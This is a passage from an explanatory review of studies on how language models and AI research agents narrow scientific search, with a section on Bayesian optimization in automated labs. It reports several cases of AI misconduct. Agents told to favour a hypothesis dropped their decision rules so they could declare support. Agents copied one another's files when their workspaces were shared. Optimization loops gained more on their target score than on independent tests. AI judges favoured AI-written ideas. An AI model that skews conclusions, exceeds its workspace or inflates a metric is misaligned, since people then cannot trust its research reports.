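Letting an AI choose instead might narrow the range further. The AI judges in the study agreed only weakly with the scientists, with correlations no higher than 0.35, and rated almost every hypothesis as fairly good. They also favoured AI hypotheses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave these an average novelty score of 6.67, compared with 4.36 for the human authors' hypotheses. Laboratories that used the same judge would apply the same preferences to proposals that were already similar.

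### Why would models agree?

One likely cause is that language models learn from much the same published text. Li and colleagues suggest that each model already combines a large, overlapping body of knowledge, so adding another model contributes less that is new than adding another scientist. They didn't test this, but two other findings fit it. Bao and colleagues found that models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies, and Bisht and colleagues found only a small difference, with similarity of 0.66 against 0.64 for materials science. If each company's own methods made its models alike, the difference should be much larger, so the cause is probably something the companies share. That could be the text, the design of the models or the way companies tune them.

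To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different texts. Jia and colleagues did something similar with their much simpler chemistry models, but no one has run a comparable experiment on the large models that propose hypotheses.

Published text also leaves out most failed experiments. Suppose ten laboratories have each tried an attractive idea, found that it doesn't work, and published nothing. The idea then appears untried in the literature, so a model trained on that literature may recommend it to an eleventh laboratory. Every other model lacks the same information and may recommend it too. Bao and colleagues think the missing failures may also explain the shortage of null hypotheses.

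There is good evidence that models predict less well when failures are missing from their training data. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues skewed a dataset of chemical reactions towards successes as strongly as the published literature is skewed. The correlation between a model's predictions and the real outcomes fell from 0.78 to 0.49. In a 2025 study by Toniato and colleagues, a model's accuracy on one family of reactions rose from 52.9% to 54.9% after further training on 22 successful reactions, and to 58.6% when 748 artificial failures were added to those 22. With 220 successes, however, training on successes alone did better. Both studies measured accuracy, so they support only the first half of the explanation. Nobody has shown that adding failures makes models propose more varied hypotheses.

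Preference tuning, which trains a model to give the answers that human or AI raters prefer, could reduce variety even if the raters' judgement is sound. Imagine a model that proposes one familiar idea 40% of the time and four unusual ones 15% of the time each. If raters like the familiar idea better and tuning triples its weight relative to the others, its share becomes

(3 × 0.40) / (3 × 0.40 + 0.60) = 0.67

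and each unusual idea's share falls to about 8%. The effective number of ideas, calculated from the entropy, drops from 4.5 to 3. If several companies hire raters with similar tastes, tuning would favour the same familiar idea in all their models.

Bisht and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues, which found that this kind of training reduces the variety of a model's answers. Bisht and colleagues' own experiment can't show whether tuning caused the similarity they observed, because it didn't include untuned versions of the models. Bao and colleagues did compare three models with their untuned versions, but only on how often they proposed null hypotheses. The tuned version of one model proposed 71% fewer null hypotheses than the untuned version. Another proposed 91% fewer, and the third proposed 3% more. Tuning alone probably doesn't explain the similarity, because companies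 also tune the reasoning models, which proposed more varied hypotheses.

Models may also become more alike by learning from one another. Companies often train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, a process called distillation. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a model trained only on number sequences from another model picked up that model's biases, although nothing in the numbers revealed them. A model could inherit a preference for familiar hypotheses in the same way, even if its training data contained no hypotheses. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that when each generation of models learns from text written by the previous one, the output becomes less varied, with rare material disappearing first.

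Both experiments show that such effects can happen, but neither measured scientific hypotheses. This explanation has the least direct support of the four. It makes the testable prediction that models will become more alike with each generation as AI-written papers accumulate in their training text. The opposite has happened so far in Bao and colleagues' data, where the reasoning models, which are generally newer, were more varied.

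## Do AI agents narrow their methods as they work?

An AI agent that carries out a research project proposes hypotheses, chooses data and methods, interprets results and decides when to abandon an idea. It can narrow the search at any of these points. When researchers asked agents for one short analysis, the agents varied their methods roughly as much as people do. But agents that spent hundreds of steps or several days on one problem tended to settle on one kind of approach and keep refining it.

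### Forty analyses of one dataset

The best evidence against narrowing comes from *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026). Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three teams of social scientists had already studied that question with the same data. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times, from the plan to the written conclusion, with no memory of its earlier runs. The study compared the agents with 20 of the human teams, chosen at random.

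Most teams and runs tried several specifications. A specification is one complete way of doing the analysis, including the choice of countries, survey years, immigration measure and statistical model.

| | Human teams | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of estimates per team or run | 15.9 | 17.9 | 52.9 |
| Median overlap between two specifications | about 0.45 | 0.70 | about 0.45 |
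| Included Eastern Europe | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Used all available countries | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Estimates that could be zero | 58.5% | 60.8% | 76.8% |

The overlap is the number of choices that two specifications share, divided by the number that appear in either. If each makes ten choices and they share six, the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' diversity and that Claude Code exceeded it. This holds for the number of estimates, which measures how broad a single run was. The overlap mostly measures how similar different runs were, because more than 90% of each agent's pairs came from different runs. By that measure, Claude Code's runs differed about as much as the human teams did, but Codex's were much more alike. For example, Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs, while Claude Code often used logistic regression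 as well.

Both agents also varied less than people in their choice of countries, and that choice had caused much of the disagreement among the human teams. But the agents tried some analyses that people hadn't. Claude Code's main specification usually included both the number of immigrants in a country and the recent inflow, a combination that none of the 342 human specifications used as its main test. The agents' estimates were still close to the human ones for most policies, so the extra variety didn't come from strange analyses that gave unusual results.

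In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) found somewhat less variety in a similar test. They had 150 Claude Code agents answer six questions about ten years of trading in one investment fund. The agents disagreed much as human finance researchers had in an earlier study, but they used a narrower set of methods. Sometimes one choice explained nearly all the disagreement. For example, 95% of the variation in their estimates of the trend in trading volume came from whether they measured volume in dollars or in shares. The two models, Sonnet and Opus, also consistently tended to use different measures, so a group of agents using only one model would have varied less.

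The agents in both experiments worked separately. Gao and Xiao then let each of their agents revise its report. Written reviews from other AI agents left the spread of estimates almost unchanged, but showing each agent the five top-rated reports sharply reduced the spread, mainly because the agents copied those reports. In trial runs without isolated workspaces, agents had found and copied one another's files. Agents that share a laboratory's files could therefore converge much more than agents working separately, like Zollman's scientists who all saw the same results.

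### Varied methods, one conclusion

Alizadeh and colleagues distinguish between the design of an analysis (the choice of methods) and the verdict (the step from the estimates to a claim about the hypothesis). Varying the design is useful because it shows whether a result depends on one choice. The verdict needs a fixed rule, such as "the hypothesis has support if at least four of six estimates are negative and statistically significant". Without a fixed rule, the analyst can use a varied set of estimates to pick a conclusion.

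To test this, the researchers repeated each agent's 20 runs with an instruction to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 runs (90%), up from two (10%) originally. Its estimates hardly changed, though. The share that were negative and statistically significant rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be due to chance. Codex supported the hypothesis in five runs, up only slightly from three.

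Claude Code mostly reached its new verdicts by leaving the decision rule out of its plans. Twelve of its 20 plans had no decision rule, and at least ten of those 12 runs supported the hypothesis. Under the original instructions, nine plans had no decision rule, and only two of those runs supported the hypothesis. Loosening a stated rule accounted for only three runs.

A milder prompt told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. It changed some of their methods but had little effect on their estimates or verdicts. The distortion under the stronger prompt therefore seems to have come from its instruction to select results.

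Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found similar effects in nearly 5,000 runs with four models and three datasets. They gave the agents personas that ranged from sceptical of the hypothesis to determined to confirm it. The rate at which agents supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes, depending on the dataset, and the personas still affected the conclusions after an AI auditor removed invalid analyses. If many laboratories gave their agents similar instructions, the laboratories could try a wide range of methods and still publish the same conclusion.

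### Three hundred edits to the same program

Those analyses were short, and the agents had no score to improve. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies longer loops in which a language model proposes edits to code that trains or instructs another model. The system runs the code after each edit and keeps the edit only if it improves a score.

They sorted the accepted edits into nine categories, such as changes to the data, the model's architecture or the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training). On a task that involved training a model to follow instructions, the Shannon entropy of the 20 most recent accepted edits fell from 1.76 to 1.18 nats (units like bits, but based on natural logarithms) between steps 30 and 300. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of methods, which fell from 5.8 to 3.3. In one longer run, this number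 had fallen to 2.6 by step 1,000.

The text of the edits stayed almost as varied as before. He and colleagues measured how much of one edit would have to change to turn it into another, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 throughout. On another task, 74% of accepted edits by step 200 adjusted the optimizer or the schedule that sets how fast the model learns. In one run on that task, the early edits included a new kind of normalization layer and longer training texts. At step 257, the model lengthened the warm-up period, in which training speeds up gradually, from 200 steps to 240, and at step 289 it shortened the period to 220.

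A laboratory could easily miss this kind of collapse, because the text of the edits keeps varying and the score keeps rising. But much of that progress didn't carry over to other tests. On a mathematical reasoning task, the score rose by 11.7 percentage points, while scores on two independent tests rose by about 4.5. Across the four tasks, the score rose 2.0 to 2.6 times as much as scores on independent tests.

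One comparison suggests that the later steps contributed little. Instead of asking the model for new edits, He and colleagues drew edits at random from 200 that it had proposed at the start. On the mathematics task, this raised the score by only 5.6 points, but 74% of that gain carried over to the independent tests. The resulting gain of about 4.1 points was almost as large as the full loop's.

### How a loop narrows itself

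He and colleagues explain the narrowing in three steps. Language models start out proposing familiar edits more often because their training text contains many of them. Small adjustments are also more likely to produce a reliable gain and be accepted, while structural changes help more on average but often make results worse at first. The system then shows the model its accepted edits, which leads the model to propose more like them.

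Suppose that a model proposes adjustments and structural changes equally often, and that the system accepts 30% of the adjustments and 10% of the structural changes. Adjustments then make up 75% of accepted edits. If the model's next proposals have the same proportions as its accepted edits, adjustments make up 90% of the next batch of accepted edits and 96% of the one after that. Real models' proposals don't match their accepted edits so exactly, but they would still drift toward adjustments, whichever kind of edit is worth more.

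The remedies that He and colleagues tested had very different effects. The table gives results after 300 steps, averaged over the four tasks.

| Remedy | Effective number of methods | Share of the gain that carried over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 44% |
| Higher sampling temperature | 3.5 | 46% |
| Self-reflection | 3.6 | 48% |
| Penalty for ideas like earlier ones | 4.5 | 56% |
| Reward for covering more groups of ideas | 4.9 | 59% |
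| Diversity-aware sampling | 5.5 | 79% |

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, hardly helped, probably because it changed the details of an edit more than the kind of edit. Self-reflection, in which the agent reads a summary of what it has learned so far, didn't help much either and may even reinforce past choices. In a small maze experiment in *APEX* (2026), a self-reflecting agent kept repeating a route to a reward of 40 and never found a reward of 80, which an agent with no memory sometimes found.

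Diversity-aware sampling is He and colleagues' own method. At each step, the model proposes several edits, and the system favours those from categories that have been rare lately. With the default settings, a category that made up half of the last 20 accepted edits gets a weight of 2, and one that made up a twentieth gets a weight of 20. The system also rejects any edit whose description closely resembles one of the last 200 it accepted. Every ten steps, it checks progress on a separate test and returns to an earlier version if the main score is too far ahead of the score on that test.

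The separate test gives this method an advantage over the others in the table. But 74% of the method's gain carried over to further tests that no part of the system had used, compared with 41% for the ordinary loop. The first two parts alone, which use no outside test, raised the share that carried over from 44% to 71%. This is good evidence that the lack of variety was itself harmful, since the loop could have reached nearly the same score with a wider range of edits.

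The same pattern appeared with each of three models proposing the edits, with another coding tool, and when people sorted the edits by hand. However, most of the experiments involved small models and only three repetitions, and nearly all concerned machine learning. In a small trial on speeding up ordinary software, the number of distinct groups of ideas fell from 11 to 5.

A rule that keeps only improvements can cause narrowing by itself. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent through about 100 experiments on the design of an image-recognition model over ten weeks. One early idea produced about 80% of the total gain on a small benchmark, and progress then stalled for a long time. They attribute the agent's cautious choices mainly to this rule, which can leave a search stuck on a local optimum, as it did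 with the simulated drug-development teams. The agent recovered after people gave it access to published research and let it make more kinds of change, but other things changed at the same time, and this was a single run.

AI agents don't always narrow their search steadily. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes 10,000 experiments chosen by Claude and Gemini agents. The search alternated between exploration and exploitation, and the two agents specialized in different areas.

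### Narrow runs that differ from one another

Agents that narrow their search can still settle on different approaches. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming problem. The runs settled into five groups of similar solutions, which they call "idea basins", and stayed there. The final scores ranged from 68 to 100, and the gaps remained after a lot of further computing. A laboratory that ran the agent only once would have seen it settle on just one of the five approaches. The groups are based on an AI model's judgements about which solutions were alike, though a map built from some of those judgements correctly predicted 85% of the rest.

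Cai and colleagues found that the problem came partly from the agent's memory of its own conversation. Their remedy is to start four copies of the agent from the same saved files, clear the conversation and continue with whichever copy does best. On a scale from 0 to 1, this scored 0.78 across 13 tasks, compared with 0.47 for one uninterrupted run and 0.54 for the best of four shorter independent runs, all with the same budget.

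They tested the two parts of the remedy separately on 11 of the tasks. An uninterrupted run scored 0.45. Clearing the conversation raised the score to 0.55, using several copies without clearing it raised the score to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. The agent's software already condensed long conversations into summaries, but that hadn't been enough to stop the agent from sticking to its earlier ideas.

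In one example, three of the four copies stayed close to the old solution, while the fourth moved 43 times as far as a typical step and found a better one. On a codebreaking task, however, the uninterrupted runs did better on average than the runs that were cleared and copied.

### Projects without a score

Much research has no single score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8 for each question. One question was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

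The agents handled the engineering well, and their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' early ideas. But they gave up on alternatives too soon. The agent working on personas had planned to explore three methods over 42 hours, and it settled on one after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches to building a detector and rejected them all within 14 hours. It tried no others in its remaining 110 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

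Small early tests caused much of this narrowing. If a test has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that drops every idea after one failed test will drop 70% of the good ones. Zollman's medical researchers abandoned the better treatment for a similar reason. The agents in these projects also began with their most ambitious idea, so they moved to a more modest one after each rejection. David Africa, one of the reviewing authors, observed that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

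Criticism didn't broaden the search either. AI reviewers repeatedly told the two agents that their drafts weren't good enough, and the agents responded by adding caveats and weakening their claims. They could have started new agents with no memory of the failed approach, much as Cai and colleagues did, but they rarely used new agents this way. Both original agents finished with more than half of their budget for using the model unspent.

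Two projects are too few to show how often this happens. The reviewers knew AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, and the agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing. Some of the researchers had publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Repeating one project with OpenAI's Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same problems, although that agent used its whole budget in about two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses. Stronger models may do better, but Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's more capable Fable 5.

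### Asking agents to question shared assumptions

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tried to keep AI agents from abandoning a research direction early or imitating others. In their system, Station, six agents built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. An AI supervisor makes each agent stay with its chosen direction for at least 60 rounds. Every 50 rounds, the agents must also review their work as an outside expert would.

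The system draws the questions for each review from a list. One set is about the assumptions everyone is relying on without questioning, and includes an instruction to challenge at least one with an experiment. Others cover whether the agent is making endless small variations on one method, or jumping between directions before it understands why something failed.

Du and Chung gave Station the questions behind three published papers but withheld the findings. Station rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average. A centrally directed group of Codex agents rediscovered 15.4%, and three versions of AI Scientist-v2 rediscovered between 14.4% and 20.6%.

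It isn't clear how much the questions about assumptions contributed. On one of the three problems, removing both the supervisor and the reviews lowered the share from 75.8% to 57.9%, but Du and Chung didn't remove either one alone. Even without them, Station did far better on that problem than the other systems, none of which found more than 19.2%. Much of its advantage must therefore come from something else, perhaps the independent agents or the shared papers. The reviews seem to have encouraged depth more than changes of direction, since 71.7% of them led to experiments that extended or checked the agent's existing work.

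Measuring rediscovery leaves out ideas that the original authors never had, so Du and Chung also asked an author of one of the papers to rate 24 proposals that didn't overlap with that paper's findings. The author gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly for focusing on minor details. As with the unmatched proposals in *IdeaTaste*, moving away from human work didn't usually make the ideas better, at least in that author's opinion.

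### Why do the results differ?

No one has separately varied project length, the use of a score and task type with the same agent, but some of the experiments give clues about each.

How much the code-editing loops narrowed depended on how long they ran. At step 30, the loop on the instruction-following task was still using an effective 5.8 of nine methods, so a study that stopped there would have found little sign of collapse. Alizadeh and colleagues started every run afresh, so work from earlier runs could not influence which methods the agents chose.

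Using a score to decide which changes to keep makes narrowing more likely because it favours small, reliable gains. The social-science agents reported all their estimates, while He and colleagues calculated entropy only from edits that had improved the score, so some of the difference between the two studies may come from what they counted. The same concern about scores applies to automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose and test ways of making AI systems behave as intended, when they work towards a numerical target. But agents can also narrow without a score. Those in the two open-ended projects had no numerical target and still ran out of ideas. The code-editing loops narrowed by repeating what had worked, but these agents did so by discarding ideas after weak tests.

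The effort needed to try a wide range of methods depends on the type of task. Social scientists expect a good analysis to include many specifications, and an agent can add another by changing a few lines of code. In the open-ended projects, a new approach meant finding new data, designing new experiments and abandoning work already done. The agents were good at listing alternatives within a plan but much worse at replacing it.

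The difficulty of a task also affects how much separate runs differ. Cai and colleagues gave three smaller models logic puzzles of increasing size. Runs of the same model got similar results when the puzzles were very easy or far too hard, and differed most when the model did about half as well as a specialized program. A test on easy problems could therefore make an agent's runs look more uniform than they would be on research at the limit of its ability.

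## How does an automated laboratory decide between exploring and exploiting?

Most self-driving laboratories use a formula to decide between exploring and exploiting. Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, write that Bayesian optimization is the most widely used planning method because it copes with noisy results and small budgets. People can see the balance in its formula and often change it by adjusting one number, whereas the agents in the code-editing loops drifted towards small adjustments without anyone having chosen that balance.

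### One experiment at a time

Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, says the method works best with no more than about 20 adjustable settings and is meant for budgets of up to a few hundred experiments. It has five steps:

1. The laboratory runs a few starting experiments spread over the search space, often at random.
2. A statistical model, nearly always a Gaussian process, uses the results to predict the outcome of every untested experiment and to estimate how uncertain each prediction is.
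3. An acquisition function turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a score, and the software looks for the experiment with the highest score.
4. The laboratory runs that experiment.
5. The software updates the model with the result and returns to step 3 until the budget runs out.

A Gaussian process assumes that similar experiments give similar results. Suppose that before any experiments the model expects every reaction to have a yield of 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A formula called the kernel sets the correlation r between the results of any two experiments. After one experiment with yield y, and ignoring measurement error, the mean and standard deviation for another experiment are

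μ = 50 + r(y − 50)

σ = 20√(1 − r²)

If a reaction at 80°C yields 70% and the kernel gives a correlation of 0.9 with the same reaction at 85°C, the model predicts 68% there, with a standard deviation of 8.7. At 140°C, where the correlation might be 0.1, it predicts 52% with a standard deviation of 19.9, almost the same as before the experiment. With more data, the software does the same calculation with a table of correlations. The yield y doesn't appear in the second formula, so for a given kernel the uncertainty depends on which conditions the laboratory has tested, not on the yields it measured.

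### Scoring the candidates

The simplest rule is to run the experiment with the highest predicted yield. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) points out that this rule tends to get stuck on a local optimum. A laboratory could instead always run the experiment with the most uncertain prediction. This would map the whole space well, but the laboratory would spend as much effort on unpromising regions as on promising ones, and its results would never influence its choices.

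The upper confidence bound combines the two rules:

UCB(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

Here μ(x) is the predicted result of experiment x, σ(x) is its standard deviation, and κ is the weight on uncertainty. Increasing κ shifts the choice of experiments from exploitation towards exploration.

Expected improvement, the most common acquisition function, has no such weight. It is the average amount by which an experiment would beat the best result so far, f*, counting any result below f* as zero:

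EI(x) = σ(x)[ZΦ(Z) + φ(Z)], where Z = (μ(x) − f*) / σ(x)

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at Z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of Z.

Suppose the best yield so far is 70%. Reaction A closely resembles earlier experiments, and the model predicts a yield of 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points. Reaction B is unlike anything the laboratory has tried, and the model predicts a yield of 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points.

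| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound, κ = 0.5 | 71 | 65 | A |
| Upper confidence bound, κ = 2 | 74 | 80 | B |
| Expected improvement | 0.80 | 0.83 | B, narrowly |

With the upper confidence bound, the choice switches from A to B when κ passes 1.25. The two reactions have almost the same expected improvement, but for different reasons. A has a 50% chance of beating the record, but only by about 1.6 points on average when it does. B has a 16% chance, but would beat the record by about 5.3 points on average.

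Srinivas and colleagues proved that with a suitable κ, the average gap between the chosen experiments and the best possible one shrinks towards zero. The proof requires a larger κ, and so more exploration, than either value in the table. With 1,000 candidates and a 10% risk that the guarantee fails, κ would be 4.4 for the first experiment and 6.2 for the hundredth. κ keeps growing so that a few unlucky results can't permanently rule out a good option. The guarantee also requires the model's assumptions about the problem to be right.

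Expected improvement makes no comparable allowance for future experiments. It is the ideal rule if only one experiment remains and the laboratory must then choose something it has already tested. With more experiments to come, it leaves out what the laboratory would learn from a result about other reactions. Frazier describes an alternative, the knowledge gradient, which scores an experiment by how much its result is expected to raise the best predicted outcome anywhere in the space.

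Thompson sampling uses chance instead of a fixed score. The software randomly draws one possible version of the whole landscape from the model, with likelier versions drawn more often. It then runs the experiment that is best in that version. If the predictions for A and B are independent, A beats B in about 84% of draws. The laboratory therefore usually exploits but sometimes explores, and it explores less as the model's predictions become more certain.

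### Ten laboratories with the same planner

If ten laboratories have the same data, model and fixed rule, they will all run the same next experiment. With κ at 0.5 they all run A, and with κ at 2 they all run B. A larger κ broadens each laboratory's search but doesn't make the laboratories run different experiments from one another.

Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017) note in *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling* that when several machines run experiments at once, fixed rules such as the upper confidence bound and expected improvement would give them all the same or similar experiments unless something made the choices differ. According to *Simple and Scalable Parallelized Bayesian Optimization* (2020), another planner, TPE, has the same problem. Separate laboratories would have it too if they started from the same public dataset and used the default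 settings of the same software package. BayBE and BoTorch are two such packages, and Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) built *La Agente Óptima*, an AI agent that sets up and supervises experiments, on both.

Laboratories that keep their results to themselves will usually have different models, because their random starting experiments give them different data. Even a small difference can change which experiment a laboratory runs. If one laboratory's model estimated the standard deviation for B at 9.8 instead of 10, B's expected improvement would fall to 0.79, and that laboratory would run A while the others ran B. Random starts don't help laboratories that pool their data, because those laboratories would all have the same model again.

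Thompson sampling can lead laboratories to choose different experiments even when they share all their information. If ten laboratories each make their own draw, the chance that at least one of them runs B is 83%. Kandasamy and colleagues proved that dividing a set number of experiments among several machines in this way is almost as good as running them one after another, even though each machine chooses before it knows the others' latest results. Rosenstock and colleagues wanted scientists to maintain diversity without hiding results from one another, and random draws are one way to do that. But on average, more than eight of the ten laboratories would still run A, which is excessive duplication unless the measurements are noisy.

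A batch rule avoids most of the duplication. In *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012) developed one based on the upper confidence bound. The software can lower an experiment's uncertainty as soon as a laboratory starts it, because the uncertainty doesn't depend on the result. Suppose κ is 2 and the first laboratory takes B. If the standard deviation for B then falls from 10 to 3, B's score falls from 80 to 66, and the second laboratory gets A, which scores 74. Desautels and colleagues proved that choosing in batches increases the total loss by only a constant factor, however large the batch. The rule works only if the software knows what every laboratory is running, and competitors may not want to reveal that.

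These methods only delay agreement between laboratories. As results accumulate, the models' uncertainty falls and the laboratories choose experiments closer to the same optimum, which is the right outcome if that optimum is real and worth finding.

### What no acquisition function can do

An acquisition function scores only the experiments in the search space. If reaction C needs a solvent that nobody included in that space, it has no predicted yield or uncertainty estimate, so the laboratory would never choose it, however large κ is.

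*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) advises researchers to include as few variables as they reasonably can, because a few experiments can't support a reliable model of a large search space. With ten levels for each variable, three variables give 1,000 combinations and six give a million. But if researchers choose the variables and ranges by habit, that habit limits every experiment the planner can choose. The students in Jia and colleagues' study rarely strayed from pH 8. If they had given a planner a range of pH 7.5 to 8.5, it could have searched that range perfectly without ever testing an acidic solution.

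The kernel can also lead a laboratory to miss experiments within its search space. If it treats distant experiments as closely related, the model will assign low uncertainty to regions where nobody has measured anything, and a narrow peak there will get a low score. Laboratories that use the same kernel would then miss the same peak, even with different random draws.

Standard Bayesian optimization also requires a fixed sequence of steps, which it treats as one experiment. Torresi and Friederich give the example of perovskite solar cells, which laboratories build layer by layer and can test for efficiency only when complete. Their version can use measurements from intermediate stages to decide whether to finish a sample or start another. This makes the search more flexible, but people still define the stages.

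The objective also limits the search. If a planner is set to maximize yield, its objective does not reward investigating a low-yield reaction that reveals a new mechanism. Zeng and Luo (2026) measured a similar trade-off in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* They replayed 36 existing protein datasets as if a laboratory were taking 96 measurements at a time, and used the results to train a model that predicts how well protein variants work. In one comparison, they chose the measurements either at random or with the upper confidence bound, and a language model adjusted the prediction model in both cases. Compared with random selection, the upper confidence bound raised the score for identifying the best variants from 0.36 to 0.41, but lowered the correlation between predicted and actual rankings across all variants from about 0.57 to 0.52. A laboratory that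 searches for the best variant may therefore collect data that give a less accurate picture of the rest, which matters if other laboratories reuse the data for a different purpose.

King states the general limit: "A scientist can discover only what its language enables it to represent." Someone has to change the search space from outside the optimization, though an AI agent can sometimes suggest the change. When Möller and colleagues' agent narrowly missed a target in a liquid-mixing experiment, it concluded that the available ingredients probably couldn't reach the target and recommended changing them. The acquisition function alone could only have selected more mixtures of the same ingredients.

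### When a language model does the planning

Language-model planners usually have no formula for exploration. They receive a description of the problem and a list of past results, then propose the next experiment. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) explain that Bayesian optimization fits a new model to each problem as results arrive, while a language model's internal settings stay fixed and only its prompt changes. The balance between exploration and exploitation is therefore set implicitly by the prompt and the model's training.

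Redko and colleagues gave three language models 50 attempts at each of several hundred mathematical problems without telling them what they were optimizing. They compared the models with CMA-ES, a standard method that samples around a moving centre and adjusts how widely it samples. The table shows averages for the three models.

| Type of problem | Problems won by language model | Problems won by CMA-ES | Space explored by language model | Space explored by CMA-ES |
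|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random formulas with many local optima | 82 | 18 | 35% | 45% |
| Physical systems with isolated optima | 40 | 60 | 22% | 71% |
| Standard tests with two settings | 26 | 22 | 26% | 37% |
| Standard tests with five settings | 13 | 35 | 20% | 41% |

The language models mostly stayed close to the best point they had found. In a separate test, Redko and colleagues gave each model ten random points and asked for five more. The next proposal was always closer to the best of the ten than to any of the others, and telling the models to act as Bayesian optimizers didn't make them less greedy. Staying close worked well when good solutions were common and badly when the only good one was elsewhere. Some models explored more than others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro explored 71% of the space on the random formulas, but only 14% on the physical systems.

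Staying close to the best point can help. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), searches that made more local refinements tended to get better results on a route-planning task and an equation-finding task. Making a model's answers more random is a poor substitute for planned exploration. In *DORA Explorer* (2026), a language model choosing among slot machines committed early to a poor one at ordinary temperatures. Higher temperatures reduced that problem but stopped the model from consistently using the best machine after finding it. Thompson sampling is also random, but its randomness shrinks as evidence accumulates.

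Almasi, Carbonati and Anahideh (2026) tried to make the balance between exploring and exploiting explicit in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization*. When they used one prompt to have a language model both choose a strategy and name the next experiment, its search was unstable and often converged too early. They think the two tasks together overloaded the model, because choosing a strategy takes judgement about the whole search, while naming an experiment takes precise numbers.

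They therefore divided the work between two agents. A strategy agent reviews the results and divides a total weight of 1 among four criteria: staying near the best result, trying unexplored regions, spreading experiments evenly, and learning how the settings affect the outcome. In one of their sample prompts, the weights are 0.25, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. A second agent then proposes an experiment that fits those weights. People can read the weights at every step, much as they can read κ.

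Almasi and colleagues tested both versions on three problems, with 30 experiments per run and Llama 3.3 70B as the language model. On the task of tuning a machine-learning system, the two-agent version was competitive with expected improvement and the upper confidence bound, and beat them in some runs. On the task of controlling a robot that pushes objects, it did better than the single agent and came close to the two formulas. Both formulas beat both versions on the Rosenbrock function, a mathematical test in which the optimum lies in a long, narrow valley. Progress along the valley is slow even in the right direction. The strategy agent treated this slow progress as a sign that the search was stuck, so it shifted weight to exploration when it should have continued.

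An explicit strategy can therefore still be a bad one. The experiment also doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, since the second agent received numerical weights that the single agent lacked. Zeng and Luo found no benefit from a similar arrangement in their protein datasets. When Claude Opus 5 could choose and change the acquisition rule, it scored 0.377 for identifying the best variants, compared with 0.383 for a fixed upper confidence bound. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

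For a field with many laboratories, it matters even more whether a language model uses the results it receives. Two laboratories with different data will usually get different advice from Bayesian optimization, but a language model that relied only on its training would give them both the same advice.

In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested whether language models use feedback when choosing experiments. The models chose 128 genes to switch off in each of five rounds, looking for genes that affected a particular trait. In some runs, the researchers shuffled the results so that the feedback was meaningless. On one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 relevant genes with real feedback and 57.6 with shuffled feedback. On another, the averages were 78.8 and 79.4. Its choices seemed to come almost entirely from prior knowledge.

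Newer language models make better use of experimental results. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) at the biotechnology company Genentech ran a similar test on 20 past gene screens, hiding the results instead of shuffling them. Every language model they tested found fewer relevant genes without the results, so the models had been using them. The language models gained less from feedback than a small specialized model the team had trained on 1,349 earlier screens.

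Models from different companies made similar choices, as in Bisht and colleagues' comparison of hypotheses. They chose genes involved in processing RNA and proteins more often than random selection would, and genes involved in development less often. Some of that preference may be sensible, because genes that cells need to survive prove relevant in many screens.

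## What have self-driving laboratories shown about the breadth of search?

Researchers have tested planners on recorded chemical reactions and on working robots, and some planners searched widely. But most of the tests followed one search at a time, so they give only indirect evidence about whether laboratories that share a planner would run the same experiments.

### Language models on recorded reactions

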